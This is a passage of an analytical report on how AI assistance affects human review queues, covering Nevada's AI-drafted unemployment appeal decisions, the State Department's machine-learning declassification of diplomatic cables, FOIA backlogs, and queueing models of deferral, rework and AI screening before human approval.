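Nevada has published no measured completion times for appeals with and without the software. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, claimed a reduction of up to 75% in decision times but gave no number of cases or comparison period. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer spoke as if referees were already using the system, but in March 2026 the department was still testing it on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. Making the drafts accurate had taken longer than expected. Some had cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the documents, but Sewell said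 the department had since fixed these faults.

The software cannot have cleared most of the backlog, because the number of waiting appeals had already fallen below 5,000 by September 2024, before the planned launch. Delaware's results may be similarly unclear. In 2025 the state brought in both Google's AI and extra staff to clear more than 6,500 pending unemployment claims, according to WGMD's *Delaware Department of Labor Modernization to Bring Quicker, Easier Access to Benefits*. A shorter queue would not show which had helped.

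The claimed saving is plausible for long cases but not for short ones. Nevada's contract requires the draft to be correct nine times out of ten. Suppose a draft takes 5 minutes, checking it takes 20, and the referee spends the usual three hours rewriting one decision in ten. The average decision then takes 43 minutes, about a quarter of the usual time. A simple decision that a referee could write in 10 minutes would take longer with the software.

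Claimants would see a smaller improvement. If a hearing takes an hour, the referee's total time per appeal falls from 4 hours to 1 hour and 43 minutes, so the same staff can handle 2.3 times as many appeals. That would be valuable with 40,000 cases waiting. When the backlog is small, most of the delay comes from scheduling the hearing and from the 30 days a referee has to issue a decision, and saving two hours of writing would shorten neither by much.

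The time saved also depends on how carefully the referee reads the draft. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings would arise only if the review was "very cursory". The referee has attended the hearing, so they can notice an invented fact more easily than someone who sees only the file. But a hearing can last five hours, and a check of three to five minutes leaves no time to compare the draft with the transcript. A missed mistake can be hard to undo, because a Nevada court hearing a further appeal cannot replace the referee's findings of fact with its own.

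## Declassification and public-records requests

Agencies that release government documents have usually had a person read each one before it becomes public, much as Nevada's referees must sign every AI-drafted decision. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Declassification needs no request, because Executive Order 13526 automatically declassifies secret records of permanent historical value after 25 years, unless a review finds that they qualify for an exemption.

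A FOIA reviewer finds and blacks out passages that fall under any of nine exemptions, which cover matters such as national security, personal privacy and internal deliberations. A declassification reviewer decides whether releasing a 25-year-old document could still do damage.

### Why agencies keep a person at the end

An agency can release a wrongly withheld document later, but a wrongly released one is much harder to take back, because removing it from a website does not recall any copies readers have already made. By December 2022, a published volume of documents on US relations with the Soviet Union had disappeared from the State Department's website, apparently because of doubts about the classification of some of the documents, according to a question recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 5–6, 2022* (2022).

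The other reason is that the exemptions require judgement. Eric Stein, who oversaw the State Department's records, said software could find names, email accounts and some other private data but could not yet apply redactions in general (transcript from OGIS, the federal FOIA ombudsman, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023). To withhold internal deliberations, for example, an agency must consider whether release would cause foreseeable harm. Sensitivity also changes with events, so past decisions are an imperfect guide to new ones.

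Documents requested under FOIA stay closed while the request is pending, so a slow queue harms the requester. Historical records, however, are declassified automatically if nobody reviews them by the deadline, as Graviss (2023) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer (CDAO)*. A slow queue for these records therefore risks exposing secrets.

### How the State Department trained and tested its model

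Diplomatic cables are official messages between Washington and US embassies and consulates. Until 2022, State Department reviewers opened each classified cable on a screen and clicked to declassify or exempt it. According to Stein, they declassified 98% to 99% of the cables they read, so they spent nearly all of their effort confirming that old cables were safe to release.

From October 2022 to January 2023, the department piloted machine learning for this work. Five data scientists trained a model on reviewers' 2020 and 2021 decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. They then ran it on cables from 1997, which reviewers had just finished by hand, and compared the results. The training treated the reviewers' earlier decisions as correct, which Stein acknowledged was a risk.

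The model scores each cable from 0 to 1, with low scores for cables that resemble those reviewers declassified. In the 1997 test, it marked cables scoring below 0.01 for declassification and those above 0.90 as exempt, and deferred the rest to a person. The table shows the result, from the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023). The approximate numbers are based on the report's statement that 3.47% of the cables were exempt.

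| Model's result for 1997 cables | Cables | Reviewers had declassified | Reviewers had exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| No decision | 28,433 | about 26,800 | about 1,640 |
| Exempt | 883 | 164 | 719 |
| Total | 78,023 | about 75,300 | about 2,700 |

The model decided 64% of the cables, and its decisions matched the reviewers' on 99% of those. Graviss gave the Senate a figure of "over 97 percent". Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because declassifying every cable unread would have matched the reviewers' decisions 96.5% of the time.

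How the model handled the exempt cables is a better test. It marked 27% of them exempt, left 61% for reviewers and would have released the other 13%, or 346 cables. The deferral rule did send reviewers the cables that were more likely to be exempt, since about 5.8% of the undecided cables were exempt, compared with 0.7% of those the model would have declassified. Some of the 346 may have been harmless cables that a reviewer had exempted by mistake.

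### The first live review

In March 2023 the department began using the model on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. The software took 20 to 30 minutes to do what had taken reviewers a year. Its first run decided 61% of the cables. Reviewers then checked all 1,427 exemptions and a random 1,587 of the 72,891 declassifications. They agreed with 86.9% of the exemptions and 99.9% of the sampled declassifications, according to a poster by the department's data scientists (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024, *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*).

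The data scientists retrained the model with the reviewers' answers, and the undecided share fell from 39% to 8%. Retraining may not account for the whole drop. The lower threshold on the poster is 0.10, compared with 0.01 in the first run, and if the department did relax it, that change alone would have moved cables out of the undecided group.

In a second check of a sample meant to catch the software's errors, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of 2,037 declassifications but only 58.1% of 405 exemptions. Stehle and colleagues traced the low agreement on exemptions to reviewers who had misread the guidance. Agreement recovered after the department explained the policy again.

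By the end, people had reviewed 20% of the cables, and the department had accepted the model's decision to declassify the other 80%. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review programme, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that human experts would continue "exercising final judgment". A person does check every exemption, but about 97,000 cables were declassified on the basis of a sample, which makes this exception review rather than full review. At the 0.5% disagreement rate in the second check, reviewers would have withheld roughly 490 of those cables. Reviewers reading every cable by hand would also miss some, but the checks did not measure how many.

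### What the department saved

Charlston put the reduction in labour at more than 60%, including the data scientists' time. Stehle and colleagues put the saving in reviewers' time alone at over 80%. Graviss spoke of saving "thousands of staff-hours per year". A thousand hours spread over 97,000 unread cables is about 37 seconds per cable, so a saving of a few thousand hours would mean that reviewers had been spending only a minute or two on each.

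The annual review now takes 20 weeks instead of a year. The computing takes half an hour, so practically all of the 20 weeks is spent on other work, such as checking samples, retraining the model and reading the undecided cables. A faster machine would not noticeably shorten the review.

By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The number of cables to review is growing quickly, and Charlston expected it to exceed 650,000 a year by 2030. If people still read 20% of them, they would read 130,000 a year, slightly more than the entire 1998 collection. Their workload would then be roughly what it was before the pilot. Without the model, the department would need more than five times the staff.

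Email will be harder to review. The department's classified emails reached 12 million in 2018 and will be due for review in 2043. Reading a fifth of them would mean reading 2.4 million emails from a single year. Stein also warned that a model built for cables, which have a standard format, would probably fail on an email with several kinds of attachment.

The 20-week figure overstates the gain for historians, because declassified cables still have to reach the public. Federal News Network reported that the department's first release, in late 2023, contained dozens of cables. The department planned to add more every month. In December 2024 the department and the National Archives were still working on the transfer of the central foreign policy files for 1980, according to the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024* (2024). Timothy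 Kootz, a State Department records official, said his office was trying to "open the floodgates" for documents from 1997 onwards, which are in more accessible formats, and that about 3% of cables were exempt or awaiting a referral. A cable that contains another agency's secrets has to go to that agency for a decision, so its completion time depends on an outside office, as with many delayed gun checks.

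These minutes come from a committee of outside scholars that advised the department on declassification. President Trump dismissed all nine members in late April 2025, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The American Historical Association wrote that the dismissals halted the committee's legally required work. The committee can therefore no longer ask how many of the model's declassifications were wrong.

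### The federal backlog

Agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, 13.7% more than the year before, and processed a record 1,635,055, according to the Justice Department's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. They received about 4% more requests than they processed, so the number of open requests grew by about 72,000.

Agencies count a request as backlogged only after it has passed its legal deadline, normally 20 working days. At the end of fiscal 2024 the backlog was 267,056 requests, a third more than a year earlier, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that the backlog rose another 27% in fiscal 2025 at the 15 cabinet departments and 10 independent agencies.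 If it rose at the same rate in the rest of the government, the total reached about 339,000.

Staff cuts made this worse. Full-time FOIA staff at those 25 agencies fell by 16% in the same year. Shaw (2026) counts more than 600 federal information specialists who have resigned or lost their jobs since the start of the second Trump administration (*Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*). If requests to the 25 agencies grew as fast as requests across the government, each remaining employee had about 35% more requests to handle. Without the cuts, the increase would have been about 14%. Demand alone would probably have lengthened the queue, but the loss of staff accounts for more than half of the extra load per person.

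The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 fell in the next fiscal year, so these figures don't include it. If every agency had stopped processing for those 43 days and requests had kept coming at the 2025 rate, about 200,000 would have accumulated. The true number is lower if some offices stayed open. Agencies that were already falling behind had no spare capacity to clear the added requests.

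Some agencies reduce the backlog by closing requests without reviewing them. In August 2025, the Energy Department told people who had filed requests before 1 October 2024 to email if they were still interested, as part of an effort to close large numbers of old cases, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). If the requester doesn't reply in time, the request is closed by default. This sensibly removes requests that nobody cares about any more, but it also removes those of people who changed their email address or missed the notice.

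### Why simple and complex requests wait separately

Most agencies sort requests into a simple track, for those involving few records, and a complex track. The Defense Department took an average of 30.3 days for simple requests and 199.7 for complex ones in fiscal 2024, according to FOIA Advisor's *Defense Dep't posts annual report*. The Brechner project put the government-wide average for simple requests at 44 days, up from 39. These are means, so the median requester probably waits less.

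Splitting a team usually lengthens waits, but it can shorten them when cases differ greatly in size. Suppose an office works on one request at a time, at 80% utilisation. Nine requests in ten take an hour and the tenth takes 21 hours, so the mean is 3 hours. With a single queue, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an average wait of 30 working hours, because one-hour requests often get stuck behind 21-hour ones. Now suppose the office reserves 30% of its capacity for simple requests and 70% for complex ones, matching their shares of the work.

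| Mean completion time, in working hours | One queue | Separate queues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 31 | 10 |
| Complex requests | 51 | 90 |
| All requests | 33 | 18 |

The average time falls by almost half with the same staff and the same work, but complex requests take longer. Separate queues also encourage people to narrow their requests, since a narrower request may qualify for the faster track. This is harder on journalists and researchers who cannot narrow their questions.

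An average based on completed requests also leaves out those still waiting. The State Department's average processing time was 190 days, but at the end of 2023 the department had 23,864 open requests and had processed only 12,576 in the previous fiscal year. Clearing them at that rate would take almost two years. Some requests were 17 years old in December 2024, when Kootz said his office was closing the oldest first. That policy is fair to the people who have waited longest, but it raises the published average.

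### The limit on speed-up under full review

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a task helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. His reasoning applies equally to an office in which a person must approve every document. If h is the share of the work that only people can do, and software makes the rest s times faster, capacity rises by a factor of

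1 / (h + (1−h)/s)

Suppose a document takes 10 minutes of staff time, 2 for finding and sorting and 8 for reading and redacting, so h is 80%. Software that makes finding and sorting ten times faster raises capacity by 22%. Software that does it instantly raises capacity by 25%, from 6 documents an hour to 7.5. To raise capacity further, an agency has to reduce the time spent reading and redacting. If suggested redactions also cut the reviewer's 8 minutes to 6, the total gain is 67%, provided the reviewer still reads carefully enough to notice what the software missed.

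The cable review got past this limit by having people read only 20% of cables, so the same reviewers could in principle handle five times as many. FOIA offices can't easily copy this approach, because far more of their documents need some redaction. Only 12% of requests in fiscal 2024 ended in full release, according to the Brechner project, whereas reviewers had declassified nearly every cable.

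A 25% gain at every agency could still let the government process about 2.04 million requests a year. That is some 337,000 more than it received in fiscal 2025, enough to clear a backlog of 339,000 in about a year. But if requests kept growing at the fiscal 2025 rate of 13.7%, they would exceed the new capacity within two years. Software may contribute to that growth. Kootz said bots had probably submitted many of the 25,000 requests his department received in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information* lists repetitive and voluminous requests among the causes of delay, along with agencies' poor technology.

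An agency that recognises a repeated request can reuse its earlier review. The State Department built a tool that compares new requests with old ones and finds records the department has already released. If one request in five needed no new reading or redaction, and all requests were equally long, the reviewers' work would fall by a fifth. The agency could combine this gain with the equally large one from instant search in the example.

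Measured results for FOIA are scarce. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services was testing AI on its requests in November 2026 to make its programme more efficient and responsive. The State Department closed 12,576 requests in fiscal 2023 and more than 20,000 in the year to December 2024, during which it introduced the matching tool. However, it was also expanding a new office in Charleston, South Carolina, which Kootz credited with the faster pace. Requests received rose by about the same proportion, nearly 60%, so the department was still falling behind.

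## Models for deciding how much work to send to reviewers

The State Department's model sent a cable to a reviewer whenever the cable's score fell between two fixed thresholds. Fixed thresholds suit a yearly collection because nobody adds to it during the review. But social media posts, claims and AI-written drafts keep arriving, and the number of reviewers on duty changes from hour to hour, so fixed thresholds can send reviewers far too much work one day and too little the next.

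Three recent mathematical models address how much work to send to reviewers. One adjusts the rule for deferring work to reviewers according to the length of the queue. Another calculates when AI drafts meant to shorten the queue will lengthen it instead, and a third adds a machine that screens work before people see it. None of the three was tested on records from a working review team.

### A deferral rule that responds to the queue

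Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every 4 million posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes how platforms typically choose which posts reviewers see. For each new post, a model estimates the average harm of similar posts. The platform removes the post if the estimate is above an upper threshold, keeps it if below a lower one, and otherwise sends it to a reviewer.

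Suppose the thresholds in the running example defer 10% of cases to a team that can clear 125 a day. On a day with 1,400 cases, the team receives 140, which is 15 more than it can clear. On a day with 700, it receives 70 and has time for 55 more, some of which the machine may have got wrong.

Thresholds on average harm can also send the wrong posts to review. Suppose that half of memes do 0.1 units of harm and half do 0.1 units of good. Their average is zero, so a threshold would treat them as ideal cases for review, yet the machine loses only 0.05 units per post on average by guessing. Suppose also that nine in ten health tips do 1 unit of good and the other one does 5 units of harm. They do good on average, so a threshold would keep them all without review, but this lets through an average of 0.5 units of harm per post. Reviewing a health tip therefore prevents ten times as much loss as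 reviewing a meme.

Lykouris and Weng's rule, which they call BACID, weighs the value of a review against the length of the queue. When a post arrives, the machine keeps it if posts of its type do more good than harm on average, and removes it otherwise. The platform then calculates r, the expected loss per period from that decision, and multiplies it by ℓ, the number of periods for which people would view the post. It sends the post to review if

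β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β is a weight. If the post does not meet this condition, the machine's decision is final.

Q is a proxy for the delay that one more case would cause. By Little's law, the total time that posts spend waiting equals the sum of the queue lengths over all periods, so short queues keep the total delay small. The weight determines how long a queue the platform accepts in exchange for more reviews. Lykouris and Weng set the weight to 1/√(K × ℓmax), where K is the number of types and ℓmax is the longest time for which people view any type of post.

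A scheduling rule decides which post a free reviewer takes next. For each type of post, the platform multiplies the number waiting by the speed at which reviewers can clear them. The reviewer takes the oldest post of the type with the highest product. The rule therefore favours types that have long queues and are quick to review.

In Lykouris and Weng's main simulation, nine reviewers work for 4,000 periods, then two work for the next 1,000, and the cycle repeats. On average they have time for 63% of the posts. Posts are either usually acceptable or borderline, and people view both types for up to 500 periods. With these numbers, the rule admits a usually acceptable post if no more than one of its type is waiting, and a borderline post if no more than five of its type are, so the queue never exceeds eight posts. When staffing drops to two, the borderline queue stays near its limit and takes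 up nearly all the reviewers' time. At most two usually acceptable posts have to wait until staffing recovers.

Lykouris and Weng measured regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised system that has the same staff but reviews every selected post without delay. BACID's regret stayed close to zero whether people viewed posts for 50 periods or 500. The five simpler policies did much worse, with regret that generally grew in proportion to the viewing time. One adjusted the share of posts in review to the expected arrivals and the staff on duty, but ignored the actual queue. It brought utilisation to 100%, so its queue had no upper limit.

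The paper also proves how badly each approach can do. Suppose one post arrives per period and a reviewer needs two periods per post on average. A machine working alone has a regret of r × ℓ/2. Sending every post to review has a regret of at least r × ℓ/6, because the queue grows until most posts get their review too late to matter. Under BACID, regret is at most a constant times

w × √(K × ℓmax) + K

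where w is the number of periods within which the idealised system can match a post with staff time. If people viewed posts for 100 times as long, this limit would rise about tenfold, while the regret of the two simple policies would rise a hundredfold. No fixed policy can do much better, since Lykouris and Weng found a case in which every deterministic one has a regret of at least √ℓmax/6.

These results assume that reviewers are always right and that a post does the same harm in every period until people stop viewing it. The second assumption is doubtful, because Meta told its Oversight Board that most views happen when content is new. If so, a review halfway through a post's life would prevent much less than half of the harm, and the rule should keep queues shorter than the formula suggests.

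BACID keeps waits short by not sending some posts to reviewers. On Meta's ranked review route, a post could wait two to four days and then time out unreviewed, whereas BACID would apply the machine's decision at once. That is an improvement for posts that would never have been reviewed. But the rule can't be used where the law gives every applicant a right to human review, and there a long queue can be reduced only by adding staff or shortening reviews.

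### When reviews also train the model

BACID needs an estimate of how harmful each type of post tends to be. The platform learns this from reviews, so it can't discover the machine's mistakes on a type of post that it never sends to reviewers. A common remedy is to assume, until the platform has enough data on a type, that the machine's decisions cause the largest loss consistent with the data. This assumption is optimistic about the value of a review, so the platform sends more of those posts to reviewers.

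Optimism can fail when posts have to queue. In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, half of all text posts are harmful and people view them for 10,000 periods. Later, videos also start to arrive. People view them for only 1,000 periods, but 95% are harmful. With the paper's settings, the platform admits text posts until about 36 are waiting, but never more than eight videos. Text posts arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, so the text queue stays longer than the video queue and the scheduling rule always picks from it.

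Reviewers saw no videos in 100,000 periods. The machine's estimate of the videos' harm stayed at zero, so the machine left them all online. At the simulated arrival rate, about 36,000 of them would be harmful.

Lykouris and Weng solved this with a second queue that holds at most one post. A post enters when the queue is empty and the platform can't yet tell whether posts of that type do more harm than good. Reviewers take it before any other post. The improved system soon classified the videos as harmful, and learning took up little of the reviewers' capacity because the second queue held only one post at a time. The State Department's random checks of cables marked for declassification served a similar purpose.

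Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main terms of the upper bound on regret after T periods are w√(K × ℓmax) and Kℓmax/√T. The regret from learning therefore shrinks as reviews accumulate. A real platform has too many types of post to keep a queue for each, so another version groups posts by how long they take to review and predicts their harm from shared features. Its bound depends on the number of groups and features instead of the number of types. All versions assume that the harmfulness of each type stays the same, which would not hold if users changed their posts to avoid detection.

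### How rework can lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo used the waiting-time formula from the first section to work out when AI help makes a queue longer. In their model, software drafts an answer with almost no human time, and a person spends r hours checking it. Most drafts then need no more work, but in some the reviewer misses an error, and the same team later spends R hours correcting it.

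Let λ be the number of cases that arrive per hour, τ the mean work per case in hours, and q the mean of the squared work. For a team that can do one hour of work per hour, the formula for the mean wait becomes

λq / (2(1 − λτ))

Squaring gives long cases extra weight. A 5-hour case adds 25 times as much to q as a 1-hour case. AI can therefore reduce the mean work per case and still lengthen the wait. This happens when

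q(AI) / q(manual) > (1 − λτ(AI)) / (1 − λτ(manual))

The right-hand side is the team's spare capacity with AI divided by its spare capacity without AI. If AI increases q by a larger factor than it increases spare capacity, cases wait longer.

Suppose 0.6 cases arrive per hour and manual work takes exactly one hour per case. Utilisation is 60%, the mean squared work time, q, is 1, and the mean wait is 0.75 hours. With AI, each review takes 0.3 hours, and 10% of cases need 5 more hours of correction. The mean work time falls to 0.8 hours and utilisation to 48%. But the mean wait increases to 1.67 hours, because q rises to 2.89 while spare capacity grows only 1.3 times.

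The mean completion time, including the work itself, has risen from 1.75 hours to almost 2.5, even though the average work per case has fallen by 20%. Nine cases in ten now take 18 minutes of work instead of an hour, so a manager who looked only at the work per case would mistake the change for a clear success. The table shows the same example at other arrival rates.

| Cases per hour | Mean wait, manual work | Mean wait, with AI |
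|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 hours | 0.57 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.75 hours | 1.67 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.50 hours | 4.65 hours |
| 0.95 | 9.50 hours | 5.72 hours |
| 1.1 | no limit | 13.2 hours |

The lines cross at about 0.90 cases an hour. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to its limit that any reduction in mean work outweighs the delays from long corrections. AI therefore helps a team most when it is struggling to keep up, and a team with time to spare may be better off without it.

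The wait here depends more on how long each correction takes than on the total time spent on corrections. If half of all cases needed one extra hour, instead of a tenth needing five, the mean work would still be 0.8 hours but the wait would be only 0.51 hours. Reducing the time needed to correct the worst errors can therefore shorten a queue more than speeding up the typical review.

Bartolucci and Vivo prove that if all tasks are alike, using AI for only some of them never gives a shorter wait than the better of using it for all or for none. But an overloaded team has to move enough work to AI to bring utilisation below 100%, which at 1.1 cases an hour means more than 45% of cases. In practice tasks differ, and a team could use AI for routine ones and handle risky ones by hand.

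The model treats the team as a single worker who finishes each case, including any correction, before starting the next. In practice, errors are usually found later. If the corrections in the example arrived at random moments as separate 5-hour jobs, the mean wait would still be about 1.5 hours. But if reviewers could interrupt a correction whenever a new draft came in, new drafts would wait only about 2 minutes, and a correction would take about 8 hours to complete. Waits would also be shorter with a large team, because one long case would not occupy everybody.

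Corrections made by another organisation don't lengthen the queue, so the AI route looks better than it is. Similarly, the FBI's measures of its background checks don't include the work of the ATF agents who retrieve guns after late checks.

### Why busy reviewers check less

A rational reviewer may also respond to a long queue by checking less, as the first section mentioned. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer first glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. The reviewer then chooses the review time r that minimises

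θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The cost of an hour of review, θ, includes the delay it causes for everyone in the queue. K is the cost of a missed error, and κ is the rate at which the reviewer finds errors. A longer review costs more but is less likely to miss an error. Review is worthwhile only if the probability of an error before review, π, is above θ/(κK), and the best review time is then ln(κKπ/θ)/κ.

Suppose that a missed error is as bad as losing 10 hours of work and that κ is 2, so an hour of checking finds 86% of errors. When the queue is short and θ is 1, the reviewer checks every draft with an error risk above 5% and spends 54 minutes on a draft with a 30% risk. If congestion raises θ to 4, the threshold rises to 20% and the reviewer spends 12 minutes on the same draft.

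Under this rule, every checked draft leaves review with a risk of undetected error equal to the threshold. In the example, that risk rises from 5% to 20%. Some of the undetected errors return as rework and make the queue longer again.

Busy periods often bring harder cases. In a numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo kept the arrival rate constant but made risky drafts more common. The threshold for review rose from 11% to 33%, so riskier drafts went through unread, and the mean wait more than doubled.

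This result depends on reviewers being able to judge risk at a glance and knowing how much delay they cause. Even within the model, it is plausible but not certain that more work always means less checking, because shorter reviews also free up time. A fixed threshold is also weak in fraud detection or content moderation, because attackers can learn which cases nobody reads. Checking some low-risk cases at random would make that harder.

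### Machine screening before human review

An organisation can also try to limit its reviewers' workload by having a second AI model check the work first. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a system in which AI workers produce drafts, a judge (another AI model) can reject them, and a person must approve every result before release (full review). Drafts rejected by the judge or the person go back to an AI worker for another attempt.

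The judge can reject a correct draft or accept a wrong one. In the paper's main example, 30% of drafts are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 drafts, it passes 63 correct drafts and 6 wrong ones, so the reviewers read 69 and approve 63. Without the judge, they would read all 100 and approve 70.

Screening therefore raises the number of approvals per 100 human reviews from 70 to 91, but lowers the number per 100 drafts from 70 to 63. Whether it helps depends on which resource is scarcer. If reviewers are the bottleneck, 30% more approvals from the same reviewing time is a large gain. If the AI workers are already fully busy, each correct draft the judge rejects takes up time that could have gone to a new task, so more screening means fewer finished tasks, a problem Lin and Zhang call the rework trap.

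The table applies the paper's formulas to an example in which the AI workers can produce 100 drafts per hour, the judge can screen 90, and each reviewer can read 10. The paper does not specify the unit of time. The last three columns give the number of tasks finished per hour.

| Reviewers | Best share to screen | Best share | Screen everything | Screen nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 46 | 46 | 35 |
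| 7 | 92% | 62 | 57 | 49 |
| 8 | 65% | 65 | 57 | 56 |
| 10 | 0% | 70 | 57 | 70 |

With up to 6.2 reviewers, the judge should see every draft. Between 6.2 and 7.2, the judge is working at full capacity, and the remaining drafts should go straight to reviewers. From 7.2 to 10, the AI workers are the bottleneck, so the organisation should screen less and leave part of the judge's capacity unused. With 10 or more, reviewers can read every draft and screening only creates rework. Screening everything would then reduce output by 13 finished tasks per hour, 7 because the judge wrongly rejects drafts and 6 because it can't keep up with the workers.

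If the organisation can cheaply add AI workers, there is no range in which it should hold the judge back. The trap is therefore mainly a danger when drafts are hard to produce, for example because each attempt takes a lot of computing or has to run in a limited test environment.

When there are two kinds of task, the best use of a judge can also depend on whether reviewers or AI workers are scarce. Suppose the judge is strict with one kind and lenient with the other. In the paper's example, 95% of drafts that pass strict screening are correct, compared with 85% under lenient screening, but 28% of strict rejections are mistakes, compared with 16% of lenient ones. When reviewers are scarce, the judge should concentrate on the tasks it screens strictly, so that people see fewer bad drafts. When AI workers are scarce, it should concentrate on the tasks it screens leniently, because it wastes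 less of the workers' time there. Between these two cases, it should screen some of each.

Lin and Zhang turn these results into a routing policy. The organisation first calculates the best steady state from its capacities and error rates. It then sends each finished draft to the judge at random, with a probability equal to the best share for that kind of task. The AI workers also start another task of a given kind only if the number they have in progress is below the calculated target. This limit leaves room for rework and avoids overloading the later queues.

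In simulations of 20 randomly generated systems, the policy finished on average 0.7% fewer tasks than the theoretical maximum in small systems, and less than 0.1% fewer in systems at least ten times as large. Lin and Zhang also compared it with three policies that let AI workers start a task whenever they were free. With a moderate number of reviewers, the queue kept growing under all three. Screening every task overloaded the judge, and screening none overloaded the reviewers. Screening the best share of tasks still overloaded the reviewers because there was no limit on new work.

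Short reviewer queues do not necessarily mean short completion times. In that comparison, 150 tasks arrived for every 140 that the AI workers could complete, so at least 7% had to drop out while waiting to start. The policy moves the wait to the beginning of the process, where it wastes no work but still delays the requester. Lin and Zhang maximise throughput and do not calculate how long a task takes.

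They also assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that each new attempt has the same chance of being wrong, whatever happened before. An AI model that fails a task once may well fail it again, and a judge built on a similar model may overlook the same errors. Both problems would make screening less useful than the table suggests. An extension of the model lets a reviewer's comments improve the next attempt. An early human rejection then has some value, because the AI worker learns more from it than from the judge's refusal.

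### Evidence from working queues

Most studies of AI and productivity measure averages, such as tasks finished per hour. Bartolucci and Vivo cite a research review that reported gains of 20% to 60% in randomised trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. These averages can't show whether a few long corrections made everyone else wait. For a team at 60% utilisation, a 15% cut in mean work shortens the wait only if the mean of the squared work rises by less than 23%, and in the worked example above that mean almost tripled.

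Bartolucci and Vivo also cite a 2026 Financial Times article by Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor. By their summary, it shows that AI speeds up individuals' early-stage work but adds to the load on later stages. This fits their account of software teams, where AI writes code quickly and senior engineers have to review and repair it. The summary describes where the work falls but does not measure how long code waits for review.

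Of the cases in earlier sections, the immigration-status checks are the closest to a test of whether reviewers check less when their workload is heavy. By early 2026, manual checks had become much slower and verifiers' error rate had doubled. The government had also lowered its accuracy target, much as the reviewer in the model accepts more risk when time is short. But the loss of experienced staff or the more complex cases could have increased errors even if verifiers spent as long on each case as before.

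The estimated rise in FBI examiners' output during the surge in gun sales is a weaker hint. They may have worked overtime, had more colleagues or spent less time on each check. The FBI doesn't publish measures of examiners' hours or the accuracy of finished checks, so it's unclear which of these explains the rise.

Reviewers may also miss errors for reasons unrelated to the queue. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about bored workers who overlook mistakes because the AI is usually right. The article reports this concern but does not measure the effect. Extra staff would help with errors caused by time pressure, which would increase on busy days, but not with errors caused by boredom, which would occur even on quiet days.

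An organisation could tell the two apart by planting known errors in the queue and comparing the share that reviewers miss on quiet and busy days. If that share doubled from 5% to 10%, about 435 planted errors for each kind of day would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The planted cases would have to be equally difficult on quiet and busy days, because ordinary cases are often harder when the team is busy.
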